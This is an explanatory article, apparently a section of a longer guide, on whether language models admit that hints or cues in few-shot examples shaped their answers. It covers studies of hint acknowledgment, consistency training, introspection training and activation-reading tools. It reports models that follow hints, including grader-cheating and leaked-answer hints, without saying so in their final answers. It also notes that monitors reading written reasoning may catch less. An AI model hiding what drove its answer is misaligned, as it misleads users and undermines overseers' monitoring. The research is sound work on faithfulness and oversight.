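Models often fail to mention even hints that are stated outright. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted six kinds of hint in 498 multiple-choice questions and gave the questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The design follows a 2025 Anthropic study, in which Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's study, acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.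 A model's maker and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning that the models wrote before answering, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. The gap could also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Keyword searches are crude too, and on these same responses they counted more acknowledgements than a careful judge did. But the gap is large, and app users typically see only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning.

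### Region, asterisks and the order of options

No published study seems to have measured how often the leading models of late 2026 mention an unstated cue in few-shot examples. The main evidence on regional, historical and framing cues is still the graded set from Balasubramanian and colleagues, which covers ten models from 2024 and 2025.

The content cues, classed as easy in the paper, were associated with the largest accuracy gaps, and all the models named them more often than the other cues. Asterisks and the order of the options had moderate effects. The models named asterisks much less often than content cues, and the order of the options least often. Reasoning models named content cues and asterisks more often than ordinary models did, but both kinds of model had low rates of naming the order of the options.

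The size of these differences is hard to judge because Balasubramanian and colleagues plot the rates on a chart and give no table of values for the language models. They describe the reasoning models' advantage as slight in the introduction and the chart's caption, but as consistent in the results. The chart also combines region, era and framing into one grade. Models probably don't mention all three equally often, since "these examples are all about Asia" is a much more natural remark than "these examples all dwell on disaster."

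The reasoning models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned cues somewhat less often than the open ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute this to having only indirect access to these models' reasoning. OpenAI provides a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and the summary may leave out a remark about the examples.

Part of the ranking could come from chance. Suppose that models mention a cue in half of the answers it changes, and that another 4 answers in every 100 switch to the cued answer by chance, with no mention of the cue. If a strong cue changes 20 answers, 10 of the 24 explanations mention it, or 42%, while if a weak cue changes 4 answers, 2 of the 8 explanations mention it, or 25%. The stronger cue gets the higher rate even though models mention half of the real changes in both cases. This could explain some of the difference between content cues and the others, though the content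 cues' large gaps are uncertain because the questions were not paired. It explains less well why models mentioned asterisks more often than the order of the options, since both had moderate effects.

The judge may also have counted too many mentions of the content cues, because an explanation of a question about Asia will probably mention Asia regardless of the examples.

### Twenty-five examples and no more candour

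In tests by Balasubramanian and colleagues, vision-language models were not noticeably more likely to mention a cue after seeing it work many times. The prompt contained 25 solved examples in which the cue always pointed to the right answer. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning named the cue about as often as they did after unbiased examples or with no examples. Ordinary models hardly ever named a cue under any condition, however large their accuracy gap.

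The judge in these tests checked whether the model had relied on the cue, such as an asterisk beside an option. "B has an asterisk, so B" would count, and a model can write that without having seen any examples. A fuller explanation would add that the option with the asterisk had been right 25 times in a row. The flat rate suggests that the examples added little to the models' explanations. That is a bad sign for the India prompt, where the cue exists only in the examples.

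Whether a cue helped or hurt made more difference. The reasoning models named cues more often when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. One reason may be that a helpful cue agrees with the rest of the model's reasoning, so there is no conflict to explain. Some of the answers given with helpful cues would also have been right without them.

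If the programmer tests his quiz app on questions about India, the cue will mostly help, and he will see right answers with explanations that never mention the cue. He would learn more from questions where the cue suggests a wrong answer.

### Reasoning that contradicts its answer

Some explanations reveal a cue's influence without mentioning the cue. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example in which a model must say whether a refrigerator or a door is closer to the camera. The model writes that the refrigerator "appears smaller and more distant compared to the door", but concludes that the refrigerator is closer. They call this inconsistent reasoning, because the chain of thought supports one answer and the model gives another. An inconsistent explanation for the sports question would be "Football has fans on every continent and cricket mainly in a few countries, so cricket has more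 followers."

Many unfaithful explanations are less polished than the one about the yard line, although researchers treated them as smooth rationalisations in earlier tests. Turpin noticed that in many of the 2023 explanations, too, the step that led to the wrong answer came near the end, sometimes after normal reasoning.

Inconsistent reasoning was more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, as expected if the model first works out the right answer and then follows the cue. In reasoning models, the inconsistent reasoning often included an open statement such as "I will conclude based on the hint". Ordinary models usually switched to the cue's answer without mentioning the cue, so the contradiction may be the only sign that something other than the stated reasons decided the answer.

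Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system could use such contradictions as a warning, though they have not shown that this works in practice. Their judge had to ignore simple double-checking but flag sudden reversals that change the answer. This would produce false alarms, because a model that catches a real mistake halfway through also reverses itself.

Contradictions in a model's reasoning might also fail to reveal content cues. They were less common with cues planted in images, and rare for the photographs of birds and celebrities, where the misleading feature is part of the scene. A model can't use an asterisk as a reason for its answer, so it has to abandon its reasoning to follow the cue. When the cue is India, the model can cite full stadiums and hundreds of millions of fans, and reach "cricket" without a visible contradiction.

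### Why models name some cues and not others

Balasubramanian and colleagues hypothesize that a model mentions a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. A cultural reference can pass for relevant information, unlike an option's position in a list. They say they have no theory of this difference. Chua and Evans similarly guess that a model's training makes some cues more acceptable to mention than others.

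The photographs are the best evidence for it. Models had to tell water birds from land birds, where the background can mislead, and blond from other hair, where the person's gender can. The gap in each case is the accuracy gap:

| Model | Birds: gap in points | Background named | Hair: gap in points | Gender named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 70% | 5 | 0% |
| o4-mini | 11 | 87% | 7 | 0% |
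| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 23 | 88% | 10 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 48 | 41% | 6 | 0% |

The size of the effect doesn't explain the contrast, because the two gaps are nearly equal for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Failure to notice gender doesn't explain it either, since many of the explanations mentioned the person's gender without citing it as an influence on the answer.

Still, the high rates for birds are less impressive than they look. A lake is some evidence that a bird is a water bird, so a model that lists the lake among its reasons is describing the picture rather than acknowledging a shortcut. Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually right even when the background was misleading, so in most cases where its explanation mentioned the background, the background probably didn't determine the answer.

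The question "Are you sure?" also fits the proposal. No model could overlook it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often changed its answer when asked it, but a challenge without an argument is a poor reason to do so.

Young's results fit less well. Of the six kinds of hint, models least often acknowledged those that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to someone's opinion (53.9%). They more often acknowledged hints that gave them unethically obtained information or a way to cheat a grader, even though these sound like the hints a model would be least likely to admit using. Young had expected low rates for the grader hints.

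"Reasonable" could mean either informative or respectable here. A leaked answer is excellent evidence, however the model came by it, but it is improper to use. Gender is somewhat informative about hair colour in these photographs, since more of the women are blond, but it is embarrassing to cite. Reading "reasonable" as informative explains why models mention the leaked answer but not why they leave out gender, and reading it as respectable does the reverse. The proposal predicts very little if the meaning can be chosen after the results are in.

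One of at least two rival explanations is that content cues may be easier to notice. Three questions about India have an obvious theme, while a reader could go through ten multiple-choice questions without seeing that the first option was always right. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't distinguish this explanation from their own, and describe gender in the hair task as both a subtle cue and an unreasonable one.

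The other possible account is that content cues share words with the answer. A model has good reason to mention India when explaining the answer "cricket", but no reason to mention that Venus came first when explaining "Venus". If so, the model names the cue only because it is discussing the subject, and the high rate at which it mentions content cues doesn't measure its candour.

The flat rate after 25 biased examples fits poorly with two of the three accounts. Repetition should make an asterisk easier to notice, and one that has marked the right answer 25 times is a better reason for choosing an option. Only the account based on shared words predicts no change. However, the rate combines results for several cues, some of them visual, and a model may need more than repetition to notice a pattern.

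Three comparisons would help separate the accounts. Each changes one thing and leaves the others roughly alone:

| Comparison | If reasonableness matters | If noticing matters | If shared words matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note calls the asterisks an editor's picks, instead of printing errors | More mentions | No difference | No difference |
| An asterisk follows the right option, instead of an extra full stop | No difference | More mentions | No difference |
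| After Indian examples, the options are India and China, instead of cricket and football | No difference | No difference | More mentions |

The note in the top row draws attention to the asterisks in both versions, so only their value as evidence changes. Because the note also makes the asterisks a stated cue, this comparison can be used to test the explanation but not to measure how often models name unstated cues. For the middle row, the researcher can check that the full stop is harder to notice by asking the model, in a separate conversation, what the correct options have in common. For the bottom row, she should subtract the rate at which explanations mention India after American examples.

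In every row she should count only answers that changed with the cue. A note about printing errors will presumably make the model follow the asterisks less often, so a rate based on all answers would mix that drop with any change in how often the model admits following them. The accounts could also all be partly right, and then every row would show a difference.

### Do more examples make explanations more faithful?

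A developer also has a broader question, which is whether adding examples makes a model's explanations better or worse in general. McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama 3 models. They used questions about social stereotypes and questions from American medical licensing exams, with no examples, three or ten. Their score is the correlation of Matton and colleagues, which compares what an explanation implies with what actually moved the answer, on a scale from −1 to 1:

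| Questions and model | No examples | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Stereotypes, Llama 70B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Stereotypes, Llama 8B | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Medicine, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Medicine, Llama 70B | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Medicine, Llama 8B | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

McMillan and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the number and quality of examples significantly affect faithfulness. Each score comes from only 20 questions, so the 90% margins of error are about ±0.3. For GPT-4.1-mini on stereotypes, which shows one of the largest changes, the 90% interval runs from 0.32 to 0.91 without examples and from 0.19 to 0.79 with ten. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 would take roughly nine times as many questions. A paired comparison might have been more sensitive, since every condition used the same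 20 questions, but McMillan and colleagues report none.

McMillan and colleagues also swapped examples between models, so that GPT-4.1-mini was given worked answers by Llama 70B and vice versa. The score fell in three of the four comparisons, such as from 0.69 to 0.61 for Llama 70B on stereotypes, and rose from 0.15 to 0.24 in the fourth. They suggest that models' explanations are more faithful after examples in the model's own style of reasoning. However, chance alone would often produce three falls out of four, and the margins of error are as wide as before.

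The published few-shot examples suggest another way that examples might affect what models mention. In one, Jamal Branch looks around scratching his head while Alan Wang seems to know where he is going, and the question is who was asking for directions. The worked answer picks Jamal Branch and cites only his behaviour. That answer is sound, but a model that sees several like it may learn that a good explanation discusses behaviour and leaves out names and groups. It could then follow that pattern even when a name influenced its answer.

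Testing that idea would require changing the content of the examples while keeping their number fixed. McMillan and colleagues list that content among the things they have not yet explored.

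## Training and tools for resisting or revealing cues

Suppose a model is asked which sport has more followers worldwide, and it answers "cricket" after seeing three Indian examples. Training could make it ignore the setting and answer "football", or make it report that the examples influenced its answer. Someone else could also detect the influence without relying on what the model writes. Progress on one of these aims doesn't guarantee progress on the others. For instance, a model that ignores a cue nine times out of ten may still not mention the cue the one time it follows it.

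### Training a model to ignore a cue

The main method for resisting cues is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a cue. In the version Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers first save the model's response to a question without a cue. They then add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option and train the model to give the saved response to the new prompt, which they can do without knowing the correct answer. Because the option is random, the cue is sometimes right, so the model should learn that the cue is uninformative rather than always wrong.

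Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on one cue, a user's suggested answer, and tested it on nine. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often the model picked the wrong option because of the cue. For the order of options, they show how often the model's choice changed when the order changed. The control column shows results for a model trained similarly on its own responses, but without cues.

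| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| A wrong answer in an example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Misleading pattern in solved bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the effects of the eight other cues fell by 37% on average. However, more than half of the improvement on the squares also appeared in the control. The effect of option order hardly fell, and Chua and colleagues suspect this is because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. The India prompt has no such text either, so the training may not help much there. The bets are the closest case in the table to the India prompt, since each solved bet looks normal and only the pattern misleads. The improvement on the bets was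 modest.

Consistency training might also make a model less likely to mention a cue, because the responses it trains on were generated from prompts without cues and so never mention one. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that had followed a cue and found that GPT-3.5 acknowledged the suggested answer in 4% of cases before training and 0% after. Because both rates are so low, the drop is only weak evidence of this effect.

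### Right cues lose their influence too

Tests of consistency training have mostly used cues that point to a wrong answer, and a model that ignored every suggestion would pass them all. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested right cues as well. They compared four methods, which differ in what they try to keep the same when a cue appears:

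- Answer matching, the method of Chua and colleagues, trains on the model's answer to the uncued prompt.
- Activation matching keeps the model's internal activations similar.
- Attention matching keeps similar the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word.
- Rate matching uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the cued option about as often as it would without the cue.

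Gupta and colleagues applied all four methods to two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The models answered with a letter and no chain of thought. Before training, a wrong suggestion misled Gemma on 49% of the questions it could otherwise answer and Llama on 56%. After training, the rates were 9% to 26% for Gemma and 4% to 35% for Llama, depending on the method.

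The training carried over less well to five cue types that the models had not seen in training. Two of the five came from few-shot examples. One was an example that repeated the target question with a wrong answer, and the other was the familiar squares, the only unstated cue of the two. These are the shares of questions on which each cue misled the models:

| Training | Gemma, wrong example | Gemma, squares | Llama, wrong example | Llama, squares |
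|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 44% | 43% | 28% |
| Answer matching | 51% | 29% | 36% | 37% |
| Activation matching | 54% | 44% | 37% | 20% |
| Attention matching | 49% | 43% | 39% | 24% |
| Rate matching | 33% | 20% | 25% | 21% |

Only rate matching clearly reduced the effect of the wrong example. For the squares, the clear reductions came from answer matching and rate matching on Gemma, and from activation matching on Llama. The Llama figures for squares are unreliable because the model often answered all the solved examples again in a list. The figure before training could be from 6.5% to 54%, depending on how one counts those lists. Rate matching also made Gemma answer (D) to 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that strongly prefers (D) will seem to resist cues that point to other answers.

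Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a cue and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Activation matching reduced the share of right suggestions that Llama followed from 66% to 18%, and the share of wrong ones from 57% to 15%. With answer matching, Gemma's shares fell from 62% to 6% for right suggestions and from 57% to 5% for wrong ones. The models had learned to give suggestions less weight, but not to distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones.

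Gupta and colleagues summarise this with a ratio:

ratio = drop in following right cues / drop in following wrong cues.

A method needed a ratio of at most 0.5 to count as selective. With cues at several places in the prompt, the ratio was between 1.10 and 1.36 for seven of the eight combinations of model and method. It was 3.55 for the eighth, answer matching on Llama, because the model still followed wrong cues almost as often as before.

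The training target largely explains the lack of selectivity. The suggestion was right in 239 of the training questions, but Gemma's saved answer disagreed with it in 144 of these, so the training rewarded Gemma for rejecting a correct suggestion. Gupta and colleagues tried correcting such answers with an answer key. On Gemma, this weakened the response to both kinds of cue by less than ordinary answer matching did, and the ratio was still 1.06. They cite an experiment by other researchers that had more success by rewarding correct answers directly, with cues that were right half the time.

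Selectivity matters more for regional cues than for a stray "I believe the answer is B", because users sometimes want regional cues to affect the answer. The teacher in Chennai, for example, wants her Indian examples to shape the answer to "What is the most popular sport?" Consistency training would probably push the model towards "football", its likely answer without the examples. That would fix the programmer's app but give the teacher an answer she doesn't want for her quiz.

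Models often default to the United States, so their answers without the examples aren't neutral. A model trained to ignore the region of its examples could give an Indian user the American emergency number.

Cues in few-shot examples are also harder to remove. A researcher can delete "I believe the answer is B" without changing the task, but if she deletes the Indian examples, the model no longer has examples of how to answer. She would have to replace them with examples from several countries and use the model's response to those as the target.

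### Facts about Hitler and Ada Lovelace

Gupta and colleagues did not test content cues. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, using biographical facts of the kind that made Llama answer as Hitler. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model facts about 44 real and fictional people, 24 harmful and 20 benign. With 32 facts in the prompt, the model without consistency training adopted the person's identity in 93% of answers for harmful figures and 97% for benign ones.

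Gautam and colleagues then applied answer matching, using only 200 prompts with facts about Hitler. After this training, the model never took on any of the 44 identities, and training on facts about Gandhi gave the same result. The training generalised better than the squares or the bets would suggest, which shows that consistency training can work on cues in the content of examples. But they list the person's name among the subjects of the facts, so the cue may not have been entirely unstated.

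Gautam and colleagues regard this result as selective because the model's answers to moral questions stayed good after facts about benign people. But the result was not at all selective about identity. Someone who supplied facts about Ada Lovelace so that the model would speak as her would now get the ordinary assistant. Attention matching was not selective about identity either, reducing the rate to 49% for harmful figures and 52% for benign ones.

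### The position of the cue and the heads that carry it

Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question, then tested cues in other places. The table shows the proportion by which each method reduced how often Llama followed wrong cues. Negative numbers mean the model followed the cue more than before.

| Method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of prompt |
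|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Activation matching | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Attention matching | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Rate matching | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

Answer matching with cues in all four places also worked for cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the front. Solved examples normally come before the target question, where the training works best. That position can't be enough, however, because most methods hardly reduced the effect of the example with a wrong answer, which also came before the question.

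The training also left in place the parts of the model that carry a cue to the answer. An attention head is a small component that copies information from earlier words to the place where the model is writing. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, identified a few heads behind cue-following in multiple-choice questions. "Reader" heads attend to the letter that the cue names, and "writer" heads carry much of its effect to the answer. These heads are already present when a model has learned to predict text, before any training as an assistant.

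Gupta and colleagues examined the errors that cues still caused after consistency training. They replaced the activity of these heads (seven in Gemma, three in Llama) with the activity the heads had without the cue. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, while the same replacement in random heads from the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training with activation or attention matching seems to change mostly earlier layers, which may then pass less of the cue to these heads.

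*Many Biases, One Circuit* reports that turning these heads down by scaling their attention can't distinguish right cues from wrong ones and requires knowing where the cue is in the prompt. A regional cue such as an Indian theme has no single location. It also names no letter, so the reader heads may have nothing to pick up, and the cue may reach the answer by a different route. No published study seems to have tested this.

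### Training a model to report a cue

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe how their answers would change if a cue were removed. They ran Qwen3-8B on prompts with and without a cue, recorded whether its answer changed, and trained it to report the result. The cues were hints in exam questions, a switch between first-person and third-person framing in stories about moral disputes, and the user's stated role in requests that a model might refuse.

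This kind of training changes the model, so the recorded results may no longer describe how it behaves. Guo and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the original answers. Some drift remained, but when the old and new behaviour called for different reports, the model's report matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral disputes and 63% for refusals, even though all its training labels came from the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the reports matched the old behaviour better.

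They also looked for a mechanism by transferring internal activity between exam prompts. Transfers that changed the model's answer tended to change its report in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the reports and answers share some processing.

Still, Guo and colleagues define a cue as a removable, continuous stretch of the prompt, and removing the three Indian lines would remove the examples along with the theme. It would be better to ask the model whether its answer would change if the examples came from other countries.

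### Causes that nobody planted

CHIVE, the method introduced in *Would this change your answer?*, can test questions of that form. It looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary use, where the researchers have planted nothing, in four steps:

1. Collect 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
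3. Have an investigating model edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have another model judge how well the results support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma said that for the inputs 10 and 2 the function returned numbers from 2 to 9, but it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The original names were much like an unstated cue because they suggested a range that didn't match the arithmetic.

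For each edit, the researchers write a claim that it changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard cases in between. This gap makes the labels less likely to be wrong because of random variation. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit does nothing, the chance that two sets of 30 responses differ by at least 50 points is less than 1 in 1,000. The training data used only ten responses per prompt, which raises that chance to about 4%.

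Training Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to judge such claims about themselves improved their predictions on new investigations, including ones with prompts from a different source. It also helped in tests with planted hints, which the training had not targeted. In those tests, the hint either changed the model's answer or agreed with the answer it would have given anyway, so the model couldn't succeed just by noticing that its answer matched the hint.

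Earlier training had generalised less. The paper cites a 2026 study by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts, whose method gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Training a model to report a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, may therefore do almost nothing to make it report an accidental theme in a programmer's examples.

The models trained on CHIVE data did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation. Models also seemed to have no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This is hard to reconcile with the shared processing that Guo and colleagues found. Perhaps a model can learn to use its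 own processing when the cues are always of a familiar kind, but not when they vary as much as the edits in CHIVE.

A yes-or-no prediction also depends on someone asking about the right edit, so the programmer would have to suspect that India mattered before he could ask about it. An open explanation could reveal something he hadn't thought of, but training models to give such explanations had mixed results. In tests with planted hints, the larger Qwen model's accuracy at attributing its answer to the hint rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller model didn't improve.

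### Tools that read a model's activations

The third aim is to detect a cue without relying on what the model writes. The researchers behind CHIVE tested three tools that turn a model's internal activations into something a person can read:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short description.
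- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. According to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, it consists of two models trained together, one that writes the description and one that tries to rebuild the activation from it.

Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim about an edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could use one of the three tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The tools also didn't help predictors from OpenAI and Google, and they still didn't help in runs where Claude Fable 5 spent a night refining the prompts and settings.

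The tools' output almost always described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever a link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of true claims. For the cricket question, such a tool would probably output "India", "quiz" and "sport", which are already clear from the prompt and don't show whether the Indian setting changed the answer.

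The same kinds of tools have done well on models that researchers trained to hide something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with natural-language autoencoders outperformed the alternatives at investigating a misaligned model. In such cases the tool can reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word, and its presence is itself a clue. With an unstated cue, the relevant concept is already in the prompt, so its presence is not a clue in the same way.

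The test excluded tools that change a model's activations, because using them would be close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. A tool that traces how information moves through the model might also find links that these three tools missed.

Better tools for revealing cues may soon matter more. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and less on its older aim of fully understanding neural networks. One reason is a concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is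 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### What a prompt writer can do

A prompt writer has an advantage over all these tools, because he can change the examples and run the prompt again.

The programmer first needs to know what to change, so he could show his examples to a strong model and ask what they have in common besides the task. Opus 4.8 did about as well from the conversation alone as the models trained to predict their own behaviour, so it's reasonable to use another model to suggest possible cues. He still has to test whether those cues affect the output.

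If the app is for users everywhere, he should vary the region, era and tone of the examples. He might keep one question about India and add others about Peru, Norway and Ghana, mix old subjects with recent ones, and write all the answers in the same plain style. He should also avoid creating new patterns, such as linking era to place by making every historical question about Europe and every modern one about the United States. The teacher in Chennai should keep her Indian examples and add the line "Answer for India", so that the model doesn't have to infer the country from the examples.

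To find out whether the original examples were changing answers, he could pick 50 questions of the kind his users ask, including some where an Indian answer would be wrong. He could then collect ten short answers to each question with the Indian examples and ten with the varied ones, for a total of 1,000, and look for questions on which the share of any one answer moved by at least 50 percentage points. By the calculation above, chance alone might flag about two of the 50 questions, so he should run the flagged ones again with 30 answers for each set of examples.

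This would miss a cue that shifts many answers slightly. To catch such a cue, he can count how often the model wrongly gives the Indian option across all 50 questions and compare the two totals. To test tone, he can swap in a plain rewrite of the same facts, and to test era, he can swap in the same kind of question about the present day.

If the answers change, varied examples may be enough to fix the app. He can also add a line saying that users may be in any country, but he should test that too, since instructions only partly overrode models' habits in past experiments. He should repeat the comparison whenever he switches to a new model.
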